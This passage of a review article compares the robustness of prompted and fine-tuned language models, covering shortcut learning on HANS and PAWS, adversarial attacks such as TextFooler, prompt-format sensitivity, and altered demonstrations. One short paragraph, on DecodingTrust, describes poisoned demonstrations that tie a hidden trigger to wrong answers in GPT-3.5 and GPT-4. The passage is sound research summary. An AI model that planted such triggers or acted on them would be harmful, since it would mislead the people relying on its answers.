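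More than one of these explanations can be true. The most informative experiments keep the model fixed and change only how it is adapted to the task. They suggest that size and pre-training explain much of the gap. Learned shortcuts also contribute, at least in models with a few hundred million weights. The new output layer seems to matter less, and few controlled experiments have tested the effect of demonstrations.

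### Shortcuts learned in training

Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, tracked how the larger RoBERTa model learned a shortcut. RoBERTa had learned to fill blanks in text during pre-training, so they could get answers from it without further training. They put a blank between the two sentences of a pair and compared the probabilities of "Yes", "Maybe" and "No", which stood for entailment, neutral and contradiction.

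RoBERTa is a prompted model when used this way. Utama and colleagues then fine-tuned it in the same format on 16 to 512 examples per label, which made it a supervised model without adding new weights. They did this for three datasets, each paired with a harder test on which word overlap is misleading: MNLI with HANS, QQP with PAWS, and SNLI with the Scramble Test. The table gives F1 for QQP and PAWS and accuracy in percent for the rest. Scores for the tuned models are medians over five random training samples, each with 512 examples per label.

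| RoBERTa | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS | SNLI | Scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no tuning | 51.1 | 62.6 | 35.4 | 51.8 | 49.7 | 64.7 |
| Tuned with the blank | 84.3 | 54.8 | 82.1 | 29.6 | 88.1 | 50.1 |
| Same, with a penalty for changing weights | 82.7 | 60.2 | 81.5 | 37.1 | 87.6 | 55.4 |
| Tuned with a new output layer | 81.4 | 52.6 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 86.5 | 49.8 |

Training raised the model's accuracy on MNLI by 33 points and lowered it on HANS by 8, so the larger drop from MNLI to HANS came partly from the model getting worse at HANS. The change was clearest on HANS pairs in which the second sentence reuses words from the first in any order. Accuracy on these pairs rose to 100% where the answer was entailment and fell below 10% where it was not, because the model had learned to answer "entailment" whenever the words overlapped.

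After correction for guessing, the untuned model's scores were similarly low on both sets, about 27 on MNLI and 25 on HANS, while the tuned model scored about 76 on MNLI and 10 on HANS.

Utama and colleagues suspected that training was overwriting useful knowledge from pre-training, so they added a penalty for moving the weights away from their old values. The model then minimises

α · L + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σ_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

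where L is the ordinary training error, θ_i is the current value of a weight and θ_i* is its value after pre-training. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between the two parts, shifting towards ordinary training as it goes on. The penalty recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost on HANS, 7.5 of the 22.2 lost on PAWS and 5.3 of the 14.6 lost on the Scramble Test. It cost less than 2 points on each original set.

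Freezing the lower 18 of RoBERTa's 24 layers, a cruder method, brought HANS accuracy back to 61.6% but cut MNLI accuracy to 76.5% and lowered the Scramble score further. Varying the number of passes through the training data did not change the overall pattern, so the number of different examples seems to matter more than how many times the model trains on them.

This is good evidence that training on a task can make a model less robust. A prompted GPT-3 can't lose knowledge this way because its weights don't change.

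But more training doesn't lower accuracy on every altered set. *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding* reports results for ALBERT, a relative of BERT, tuned with a prompt on 16 to 256 examples per label. As the number of examples increased, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 53.6% on the AdvGLUE version of MNLI and from 56.5% to 63.1% on the altered film reviews. HANS and PAWS are built to contradict a pattern in particular training sets, whereas most of AdvGLUE's typos, synonyms and paraphrases are not. Learned shortcuts therefore explain losses on sets like HANS much better than losses caused by misspellings.

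### New output layers

A new output layer, such as the one Devlin and colleagues added to BERT, normally starts with random weights, so its first answers are arbitrary. Corrections to those answers pass back through the new layer into the pre-trained layers, which adjust their features (the internal vectors that represent the input) to suit a layer that began at random. The adjustments may work for inputs like the training examples but leave the features of other inputs poorly matched to the new layer.

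*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) sets out a theory of this effect and tests it on ten image benchmarks. Its proposed remedy is to train the new layer first, with the pre-trained weights frozen, and then train everything together. By then the new layer already produces sensible outputs, so the features need less adjustment. This two-stage method was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images.

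Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on language in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*. They trained the smaller RoBERTa on the same data in two ways. The usual method added two new output layers. The other added a prompt, such as "This movie is" followed by a blank, and trained all the existing weights to fill the blank with a word that stands for the correct label. Both methods produce supervised models, so the experiment tests the effect of the new layers, not of leaving a model untrained.

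Researchers attacked each finished model with programs that search for small changes that flip its answer. One, TextFooler, replaces words with others of similar meaning. The search runs separately against each model, so the test does not favour one model by using questions chosen because another gets them wrong. Across three datasets and four attacks, the prompt raised accuracy on the attacked text by about 8 points on average.

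The table shows percent accuracy before and after the TextFooler attack on BoolQ and on AG News, where the task is to identify a news story's topic. It includes several versions that Raman and colleagues built to find the cause of the improvement.

| How they trained RoBERTa | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Two new layers | 80.6 → 28.2 | 94.5 → 42.9 |
| One new layer | 81.3 → 37.4 | 93.7 → 46.7 |
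| One new layer, trained alone first | 81.6 → 37.5 | 94.5 → 46.5 |
| Prompt, one wording | 81.9 → 35.9 | 94.6 → 48.6 |
| Prompt, four wordings averaged | 82.0 → 42.9 | 94.3 → 51.4 |

Removing one of the two new layers raised accuracy on the attacked BoolQ questions by 9 points, which supports the claim that randomly initialised weights do harm. But a model with one new layer did about as well on BoolQ as a model with a single prompt and no new layer. On AG News the prompted model was ahead by about 2 points.

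About half of the prompt's 14.7-point advantage on BoolQ came from averaging the model's answers over four wordings. Raman and colleagues correctly note that a single wording still beats the conventional method, but they did not average several conventional models for comparison, and averaging often makes models harder to fool.

They also suggest that filling in a blank helps because it resembles the model's pre-training. To test this, they trained a RoBERTa that had no pre-training. The prompt's advantage disappeared: the prompted version scored 11.7% on the attacked BoolQ questions, and the version with new layers scored 14.8%. The advantage therefore depends on pre-training, but the test doesn't show why. It would also disappear if prompting helped only by avoiding the damage that random new layers do to pre-trained features, since this model had no such features to damage. The meaning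 of the answer words made almost no difference. The pre-trained model still scored 42.1% when it had to fill the blank with "jack" or "john" instead of words related to the labels.

Prompting also lost less accuracy on ordinary text from new sources. Raman and colleagues trained models on 1,000 examples from each of five collections of reviews and tested every model on all five. On the four collections a model had not been trained on, their figures average 89.2% with prompts, 87.4% with the two-stage method and 86.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. On the collection it had been trained on, all three methods averaged between 91% and 92%.

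Scores on attacked questions make all the models look somewhat worse than they are. In a check on BoolQ, people answered 85% of the unaltered questions correctly but only 74% of those where TextFooler's changes had made a model answer wrongly. Some of the changes probably made the right answer unclear or changed it.

Most of the loss that Utama and colleagues found came from training on the task, not from the new layer. On HANS, their model's accuracy fell from 62.6% to 54.8% when tuned without a new layer and to 52.6% when tuned with one. On PAWS, F1 fell by 22 points without the layer and by 25 with it. Both versions started from the same pre-trained weights and used the same number of training examples.

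### When tuning with a prompt is less robust

*Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning* seems at first to contradict Raman and colleagues. It compares ways of training ALBERT, a model with 235 million weights, on six tasks that have altered versions in AdvGLUE. One version had a new output layer and trained on all the available examples. The others had only 64 labelled examples per label. The table gives average scores.

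| Training method | Original | AdvGLUE | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples, new layer | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35.3 |
| 64 per label, new layer | 66.2 | 50.9 | 23.1 |
| 64 per label, prompt with demonstrations | 81.4 | 51.3 | 36.9 |
| 64 per label, prompts and unlabelled text | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28.1 |
| 64 per label, several prompts | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27.2 |

The basic prompt method had a slightly larger relative drop than full training and did worse on four of the six tasks. Two additions reversed the result. In one, researchers had a model label 500 unlabelled examples and trained the next model on those labels too, over three rounds. In the other, they trained a separate model for each of four prompts and averaged the predictions.

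However, full training was still the most accurate method on the altered questions, though only by 1.2 points over the next best. The model with 64 examples per label and a new layer had the smallest relative drop mainly because its accuracy started low, at only 52.3% on one part of MNLI.

Comparing the two methods that used 64 labelled examples and no additions comes closest to testing the effect of the new layer. Prompting scored 15 points higher on the original questions but only 0.4 points higher on the altered ones, so most of its advantage did not carry over. This does not necessarily contradict the result from Raman and colleagues, who used full training sets and attacked each model separately, whereas AdvGLUE is a fixed set built by attacking BERT and RoBERTa.

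Both studies found that several prompts worked better than one. The models with several prompts also had no demonstrations in their input and were trained for fewer steps, so the number of prompts was not the only difference. As in the BoolQ experiment, averaging several conventional models might have given a similar improvement.

### What demonstrations contribute

A handful of demonstrations can show a model which labels to use and how to format an answer. They can hardly convey a rare pattern in a large dataset. In MNLI, fewer than 1 in 150 training pairs have a second sentence made up entirely of words from the first. A random prompt of 16 demonstrations will usually contain none of these pairs. The 1,536 examples in the largest training samples of Utama and colleagues would contain about nine, and most of those would fit the shortcut. (Pairs with partial overlap may teach it too.)

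Two earlier results fit this explanation. Si and colleagues found that using demonstrations from the test collection did not improve reading scores. Awadalla and colleagues found that effective robustness fell as models trained on more examples.

But the protection may come from using few examples rather than from putting them in a prompt. If so, a model fine-tuned on the same 16 examples should be about as robust as a prompted one. The experiments with OPT models described below broadly support this.

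A model can also avoid the word-overlap shortcut without demonstrations. The untuned RoBERTa had none, yet it did better on HANS than any of the tuned versions in the table. Its accuracy on MNLI was low, and demonstrations might have helped with that if the model had been able to use them.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence for an advantage of in-context learning. In its experiments, models received the same invented facts either in a prompt or through fine-tuning. Models could generally draw more kinds of conclusion from facts in the prompt, including reversed relations and simple deductions. Fine-tuned models sometimes managed reversals too, when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Fine-tuning improved when the training data also included conclusions that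 a model had drawn in context.

This is controlled evidence that a model can use information more flexibly when it is in the prompt. However, learning new facts differs from answering altered questions on a familiar task. A model might reverse invented facts well and still be misled by overlapping words.

### Size and pre-training

The classic comparisons, such as that of Si and colleagues, test a very large prompted model against much smaller supervised ones. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) removed this difference in size by prompting and fine-tuning the same OPT models, which range from 125 million to 30 billion weights and were all trained on the same text.

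Mosbach and colleagues gave each model 16 examples, either as demonstrations or as training data, and repeated this with ten random samples. The examples came from MNLI, without its neutral pairs, or from the smaller inference dataset RTE. Like the prompted models, the fine-tuned models answered with a "Yes" or "No" from their existing vocabulary, so they had no new output layer. The altered test was the part of HANS in which the second sentence reuses words from the first.

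The table shows the fine-tuned model's average HANS accuracy minus the prompted model's, in percentage points. A positive number means the fine-tuned model did better. The first and third columns of results compare models of the same size. The other two compare each fine-tuned model with the largest prompted one.

| Fine-tuned model | RTE, same size | RTE, prompted 30B | MNLI, same size | MNLI, prompted 30B |
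|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | +2 | −8 | +1 | −5 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | −8 | +1 | −6 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +2 | +9 | +3 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +3 | +8 | +4 |
| 30 billion | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

When the models differed in size, prompting again did better. The prompted 30-billion-weight model beat a fine-tuned model of 350 million weights, about the size of the larger RoBERTa, by 9 points with RTE examples and 7 with MNLI examples. At equal size, prompting had no clear advantage anywhere. A researcher who compared only the largest prompted model with the small fine-tuned ones would have credited prompting with a difference that came from size.

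Fine-tuning had large leads at 6.7 and 13 billion weights partly because prompting did not work for models of that size. With RTE examples, the five smallest prompted models had the same average on HANS, to the nearest point, which would happen if they had failed to learn the task and gave nearly every pair the same label. At 30 billion weights, prompting worked better and the two methods were level.

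The experiment by Mosbach and colleagues is strong evidence that fine-tuning doesn't have to be less robust than prompting, but weak evidence that it is more robust. The prompted 30-billion-parameter model was far from strong, averaging 71.4% on the two-label version of MNLI and 61.7% on RTE, where guessing gives about 50%. They lacked the computing power to run a model as large as GPT-3.

The results depended on when training stopped. The table uses the version of each fine-tuned model that scored best on in-distribution questions. Choosing by HANS accuracy instead made smaller fine-tuned models look robust too, but this gives fine-tuning an advantage because it uses the altered set to pick the model. Mosbach and colleagues call this unrealistic when it relies on the whole test set. They found that 50 altered examples were enough to identify the good versions, so the approach is more practical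 if someone can collect that many.

Results were similar with Pythia, another family of models, whose members were all trained on the same text. With RTE examples, fine-tuning was ahead of prompting by 2 to 8 points at four sizes from 410 million to 12 billion weights, and the two were level at 2.8 billion.

Size may also explain why these results differ from those of Utama and colleagues. In both studies, small models kept doing poorly on HANS or got worse as they trained on more examples, while the larger OPT models improved. Mosbach and colleagues point out that Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned no models larger than 1.5 billion weights. This made the effect of size hard to see in that study, because the big improvement with OPT came between 2.7 and 6.7 billion.

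However, the two studies also differ in training set size. Mosbach and colleagues trained on at most 128 examples, which would usually contain no more than one MNLI pair that fits or breaks the word-overlap rule exactly. Their larger models may have avoided the shortcut partly because they had little chance to learn it. Testing this would require fine-tuning a model of that size on all of MNLI and comparing it with the same model prompted.

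Pre-training matters separately from size. *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning* compares BERT and RoBERTa models of about 340 million weights each, trained with the same method on the same few film reviews. BERT scored 89.8% on the original reviews and 29.9% on the altered ones. RoBERTa, which had longer pre-training on more text, scored 93.5% and 58.8%. The difference of nearly 29 points on the altered reviews is larger than most of the reported gaps between prompting and fine-tuning.

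Enlarging ALBERT from 12 million to 235 million weights cut its relative drop in accuracy on film reviews from 60% to 42%. On MNLI the relative drop stayed close to 38%, although the paper describes the benefit as consistent across its two tasks. The smallest model already did no better than guessing on the altered MNLI pairs, so its accuracy could not fall further.

Size doesn't guarantee robustness either, since text-davinci-001, for all its 175 billion weights, did hardly better on PAWS than the small supervised models.

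### Training that makes models more robust

Training can remove weaknesses as well as teach shortcuts, depending on the examples. During training, Raman and colleagues slightly shifted the vectors that represent the input words in a direction that hurt the model's predictions. This raised accuracy on BoolQ questions attacked by TextFooler from 28.2% to 39.0% for the RoBERTa with new layers, and from 42.9% to 52.2% for the version with four prompts. Combining prompting with this training gave nearly the sum of their separate gains.

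Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, studied models that write code, testing each one as released, after fine-tuning on about 30,000 ordinary programming requests with answers, and after fine-tuning on the same data with altered requests. The alterations included typos, synonyms, changes of tense, and translation into another language and back.

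HumanEval problems ask for short Python functions. The table shows the percentage of them that each model solved before and after similar alterations to the problem descriptions. The average covers six models, but two of them are the same CodeLlama model run at different numerical precisions.

| Model | No tuning | Tuned on ordinary requests | Tuned on altered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, 3 billion | 20.2 → 3.1 | 25.3 → 23.6 | 24.3 → 23.8 |
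| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 28.7 → 3.2 | 35.4 → 25.4 | 33.0 → 29.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 49.4 → 20.2 | 51.5 → 45.2 | 50.0 → 42.4 |
| Average of six | 26.1 → 6.2 | 30.9 → 26.3 | 29.9 → 26.8 |

The average relative drop was 78.2% without tuning, 12.8% after ordinary tuning and 8.2% after tuning on altered requests. Here the untuned models were the least robust, the opposite of what Utama and colleagues found with HANS.

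Almost all of the improvement came from fine-tuning itself. Training on altered requests instead of ordinary ones raised the average score on altered problems by only half a point. The relative drop from original to altered problems was smaller, but partly because scores on the original problems were lower. CodeLlama gained 4 points from the altered requests, while DeepSeek-Coder lost nearly 3. Altered requests usually made up 50% to 70% of the best training mixture. Training only on changes to whole sentences gave no statistically significant benefit over ordinary fine-tuning.

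The untuned models lost surprisingly large shares of their scores for such mild changes. A StarCoder model with 1 billion weights lost about 85% of its score to character-level changes such as typos, and 78% to sentence-level changes such as a new tense. Similar losses from such different changes suggest a common cause. The alterations may have also disturbed the format of the prompt, which the tuned models had learned to handle. If so, the experiment is weaker evidence of whether the models understood the altered descriptions.

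The training data also matters for the comparison with HANS. The models tested on HumanEval were trained on varied programming requests, not on HumanEval's own questions, so they had less chance to learn shortcuts specific to that test. Their training is closer to instruction tuning, which prepares a model to follow many kinds of request, than to training on MNLI alone.

*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) compares base models with instruction-tuned ones more directly. One test changed a detail of an instruction, for example from avoiding commas to avoiding semicolons, and checked whether the answer obeyed the new version. Scores fell by 2.85% on average, and Kodavali and Singh conclude that the instruction-tuned models were more robust. This is unsurprising, because those models had extra training in following instructions.

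Their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, show no general advantage. The table gives percent accuracy before and after adding typos to half the words in each question, with the drop in brackets.

| Model family | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 49.6 → 44.6 (5.0) | 56.9 → 52.3 (4.6) |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 61.8 → 58.3 (3.4) | 50.2 → 43.6 (6.6) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 63.4 → 57.7 (5.8) | 68.0 → 60.9 (7.1) |
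| Mistral, 7 billion | 59.1 → 52.7 (6.4) | 59.6 → 53.9 (5.7) |

Instruction tuning was associated with a smaller drop in accuracy in two model families and a larger drop in the other two. The split was the same when Kodavali and Singh duplicated or removed letters instead. Most of these differences are about a point or less. The exception is the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, whose instruction-tuned version was less accurate and less robust.

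Changing the answer options reduced accuracy far more. When Kodavali and Singh replaced the correct option with "None of these", which then became the right answer, the base Llama model's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 5.4% and the instruction-tuned version's fell from about 68% to 14.8%. Instruction tuning helped in three of the four families, but only the small Gemma 2 model, at 28.5%, scored above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Both base and instruction-tuned models strongly preferred options with specific content, and the base models can't have learned this from task training.

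## Sensitivity to the wording and examples of the prompt

A supervised classifier such as BERT receives only the text it has to classify. A prompted model also receives an instruction, a layout that separates the question from the answer, and often some demonstrations. Whoever writes the prompt has to choose all of these, and eight demonstrations alone can be arranged in 40,320 orders.

Changing a prompt's wording or examples can shift a score by as much as the gap that a comparison measures, but a comparison that alters only the question does not test this effect. For example, code-davinci-002 scored 7 points higher on PAWS when Si and colleagues gave it four demonstrations instead of 16. Supervised models that generate their answers as text also take a prompt, but their developers can use the same prompt in training and testing.

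*PromptRobust* (2023), an early test of altered prompts, used typos, synonyms and changes of style, and concluded that the models of the time were not robust enough. *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (2025) altered the parts of a prompt separately, including the instruction, the examples and the output format, and found that some parts are more vulnerable than others.

### Brittlebench

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed existing benchmarks in many ways. They added typos or extra spaces, padded the prompt with quotation marks or blank lines, added context such as a persona, and had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. Some changes affect the question itself and others only the text around it. In a sample checked mostly by another model and partly by experts, 99.8% of the altered prompts kept all the information needed to answer.

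The table covers six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, with no demonstrations in the prompts. For each model and group of changes, Romanou and colleagues took the largest drop on each benchmark, in percentage points, and averaged the six. Newer versions have replaced both commercial models.

| Model | Words altered | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
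| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

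In tests by Romanou and colleagues, commercial models lost about as much accuracy as open ones when words were altered, but less when the prompt was padded. Padding lowered accuracy by less than 2 points for each of the two commercial models and by 5 to 22 points for the open ones, so the paper's conclusion that both kinds of model lose about the same amount does not hold for padding. GPT-5 was the only model whose accuracy fell much when prompts were paraphrased. It ran with minimal reasoning, so these results may understate its robustness in normal use.

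Taking the worst change in each group also makes the drops somewhat larger than they would be for a typical change. Even so, a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Writing out its reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate but hardly more robust. Its average drop from three kinds of altered wording shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

### Separating difficulty from sensitivity

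Because a drop hides how many individual answers changed, Romanou and colleagues split the variation in a model's results into two parts. Let *Y* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p_i be the share of versions of question *i* that the model answers correctly. Then

Var(Y) = Var(p_i) + mean of p_i(1 − p_i)

The first part comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and the second comes from questions that the model answers correctly in only some versions.

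Suppose a model answers four questions, each worded four ways. It gets two questions right in every version, one right in half the versions, and one wrong in every version. The total variance is 0.234, of which 0.172 comes from differences in difficulty between the questions and 0.063, or about 27%, comes from changes of wording.

In *Brittlebench*, this share was roughly half for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These are upper bounds, because Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once and so could not separate the effect of wording from randomness in the models' answers.

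Sensitivity to the prompt accounted for over half of the variation on MMLU and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models are now about equally capable on these benchmarks, so they differ mainly in their sensitivity to wording. Guessing could also explain part of the high share. If a model guesses and its guess changes with the wording, nearly all the variation counts as sensitivity to the prompt, even though the underlying problem is that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

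### Layout and five remedies

In *When Punctuation Matters*, Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025) changed only the layout of the prompt. One format might have "Question:" followed by options labelled A) and B), and another "QUESTION-" followed by options labelled 1. and 2. They tested eight open models with roughly 1 to 9 billion weights on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using ten formats. Their main measure is the *spread*, the accuracy with the best format minus the accuracy with the worst.

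The baseline was a prompt with two fixed demonstrations in the same format as the question. They compared it with five remedies:

- *Batch calibration* corrects a model's general preference for certain answers. It takes the log-probability of each answer and subtracts that answer's average over a batch of questions.
- *Template ensembles* average the answer probabilities over several formats.
- *Sensitivity-aware decoding* replaces random tokens in the input and penalises answers whose probabilities change a lot.
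- *Fine-tuning on varied formats* uses LoRA to train the model on the same content in different layouts.
- *Fine-tuning with a consistency penalty* also penalises the model for giving different answer probabilities in different formats.

Batch calibration worked best. It raised average accuracy for all eight models and significantly reduced the spread for six. Template ensembles reduced the spread for four models but lowered accuracy, partly because one bad format could pull down the average.

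Fine-tuning on varied formats gave much higher accuracy than any prompting method, but it reduced the spread for only one model. It increased the spread for another and made no significant difference for the other six. Adding the consistency penalty lowered accuracy and increased the spread for every model. Supervised training therefore doesn't necessarily remove sensitivity to layout when the model still takes a prompt, and BERT's advantage here comes from having no prompt.

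Both leading methods had weaknesses. When 90% of the questions had the same correct answer, batch calibration's performance fell the most because it pushes a model towards using all the answers equally often. Fine-tuning did worse than the baseline when its training data came from another dataset.

The measured effect of format also depends on whether researchers check the model's written answer against the correct one or compare the probabilities it assigns to the allowed answers. For Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights, the standard deviation of accuracy across formats was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 points with probabilities. A BERT classifier always chooses from a fixed list of labels, so comparing it with a prompted model that has to write its answer puts the prompted model at a disadvantage.

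Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two much larger models on ten of the tasks. The average spread was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. They conclude that scale improves robustness, while Romanou and colleagues argue that it doesn't solve the problem. These conclusions are compatible, because the large models in both studies handled layout changes fairly well, but those in *Brittlebench* still lost accuracy when the words were garbled.

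Some tasks still had spreads of 8 to 10 points for GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3. Taking a majority vote over several formats reduced the average spreads to 1.8 and 2.8 points, but required running the model several times per question.

### Training on different wordings

Changing the whole instruction is a harder test than changing its punctuation. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on the same four base models (0.6 to 8 billion weights), using a set of differently worded prompts for each task. They fine-tuned on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others with different kinds of task, so on the test tasks the fine-tuned models were still prompted models, but with extra training in following instructions.

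The score was Rouge-L, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely an answer's words and their order match a reference answer. The smallest Llama averaged 0.192 with in-context learning from four demonstrations and 0.479 after fine-tuning on one wording per dataset. The gap arose mainly because the untuned model often failed to follow the prompt's format. In-context learning also scored lower than fine-tuning on two of the other three models.

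The exception was Qwen3-8B, the strongest base model. It averaged 0.660 with demonstrations, 0.634 after fine-tuning on one wording, and 0.673 with the best method that trained on several wordings. On the least favourable wording, it scored 0.469 with demonstrations and 0.477 to 0.485 with the best fine-tuning methods. At that size, choosing between demonstrations and fine-tuning made little difference to robustness.

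Training on several wordings helped the small models much more. It raised the smallest Llama's score with the worst wording from 0.210 to 0.363. The training worked best when each batch of examples used a single wording. When a batch contained every wording of an example, the wordings pushed more than half of the model's weights in conflicting directions.

No method came close to eliminating the gap between the best and worst wordings, which remained at 40% to 57% of performance. Sadrieh and Štefánik also tested the consistency penalty that Seleznyov and colleagues had tried, and found no reliable gain over simply varying the prompts. On the Llama models, the penalty made answers more consistent on familiar tasks but not on new ones.

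### Shortcuts in the demonstrations

A model can also learn the wrong rule from its demonstrations. Suppose a prompt contains eight sentence pairs, and the second sentence repeats words from the first in every pair labelled "entailment" and in none of the others. The model can then pick up the same word-overlap shortcut that supervised models learn from MNLI, although in this case the shortcut disappears when the demonstrations change.

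In *DecodingTrust*, Wang and colleagues tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with demonstrations that contained several such misleading patterns. The effect depended on the pattern, and GPT-3.5 was more likely than GPT-4 to be misled. Counterfactual demonstrations, which are examples edited so that the correct answer changes, did not mislead either model and generally helped. This may be because seeing an example next to its edited version shows the model which details matter.

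Deliberately corrupted demonstrations were more harmful. Wang and colleagues included demonstrations that linked a hidden trigger to a wrong answer, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then made mistakes on questions containing the trigger. The effect was strongest when the corrupted demonstrations were close to the question. GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5, even though it was better at ignoring accidental patterns.

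### When correct demonstrations do harm

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on newer models in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*. They gave the models 32 labelled film reviews as demonstrations and asked them to judge ordinary reviews. They then reversed the meaning of the demonstrations, for instance by changing "I can say" to "I can't say" in a sentence praising a film, and changed the labels to match, so every demonstration was still correct.

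The table gives percent accuracy on the ordinary reviews. The last column shows results for a control in which unrelated facts, such as that the sun rises in the east, replace the reviews in the demonstrations.

| Model | No demonstrations | Ordinary | All edited | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
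| Gemma 4, 2 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

The smaller models did worse with the edited demonstrations than with none. Unrelated facts lowered performance much less, so the harm did not come only from disrupting the prompt. Qiu and colleagues suggest that when many demonstrations contain a reversal, a model may start to treat ordinary reviews as if they contain one too.

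The largest recent models' results barely changed, but the ordinary reviews were so easy for them that a moderate weakness might not have shown. Qiu and colleagues also used harder logic problems, where they added distracting facts to eight demonstrations and shuffled the statements. Accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 57.8% to 51.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 87.1% to 86.6% for the largest Qwen 3.5. The logic results are better evidence that strong recent models can cope with at least these kinds of altered demonstrations.

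The position of the edited reviews also mattered, but its effect differed between models. With 28 of the 32 reviews edited, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% when the edited ones came last and 72.9% when their positions were random. Llama 3.1 8B did worst when they came first, at 85.2%, and best when they came last, at 92.8%.

### When altered demonstrations help

Aarnes and Setty (2025), in *NumPert*, found that altered demonstrations could make models more accurate at checking claims against written evidence. For example, a company's revenue might be 5,000,000 dollars in the evidence but fifty million in the altered claim. Other changes hid a number behind # signs or put a minus sign in front of a percentage.

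They compared prompts with no demonstrations, prompts with two ordinary demonstrations, and prompts with one altered claim, labelled false, for each kind of change. They tested the altered demonstrations on only two models, each with and without extended reasoning. The table shows percent accuracy without extended reasoning. All the claims were true before the changes.

| Model and claim | Correct answer | No demonstrations | Two ordinary | Altered |
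|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3-32B* | | | | |
| Unaltered | true | 84.4 | 79.8 | 79.3 |
| Number hidden | false | 16.4 | 20.7 | 67.6 |
| Number made negative | false | 43.1 | 37.3 | 76.5 |
| Number replaced by a range containing it | true | 62.2 | 67.0 | 44.4 |
| *Gemini 2.5 Flash* | | | | |
| Unaltered | true | 82.7 | 85.0 | 81.9 |
| Number hidden | false | 25.8 | 22.9 | 29.1 |
| Number made negative | false | 54.9 | 35.3 | 74.5 |
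| Number replaced by a range containing it | true | 43.9 | 70.7 | 53.2 |

Altered demonstrations helped both models with negative numbers and Qwen with hidden numbers. Part of the gain could come from a greater tendency to answer "false", which is the correct answer to every claim with a negative or hidden number. Qwen did reject more true claims that gave a range. But its accuracy on unaltered true claims fell by only 5 points (11 in another of the paper's tables), so this tendency can't explain a gain of 51 points on hidden numbers.

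The demonstrations also showed how to interpret the changes. Without them, the models' reasoning versions often treated a minus sign as a typo and filled in a hidden number from the evidence. A person might do the same, or say that a claim with a hidden number can't be checked. Some of the improvement therefore came from learning what counts as false on the test, not from getting better at checking numbers.

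The two studies differ mainly in their questions. Qiu and colleagues combined altered demonstrations with ordinary questions, whereas Aarnes and Setty found their gains on questions altered in the same ways as the demonstrations. In Aarnes and Setty's study too, altered demonstrations gave lower accuracy than no demonstrations on unaltered true claims. The studies also differed in the number of demonstrations, the tasks and most of the models, so their effect sizes aren't comparable.

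A simple model by Qiu and colleagues accounts for both results. Let *w_i* be the influence of demonstration *i* on the answer, with all the influences adding up to 1. The total influence of the altered demonstrations is

m = sum of w_i over the altered demonstrations

When *m* is larger, the model relies more on the altered examples. This increases errors on ordinary questions if the alterations suggest a misleading pattern, but it can reduce errors on questions with the same alterations. The formula can also account for position, since a demonstration near the question may have more influence than an earlier one. Qiu and colleagues did not measure these influences directly, so the formula offers an explanation of the results, but the results do not test it.

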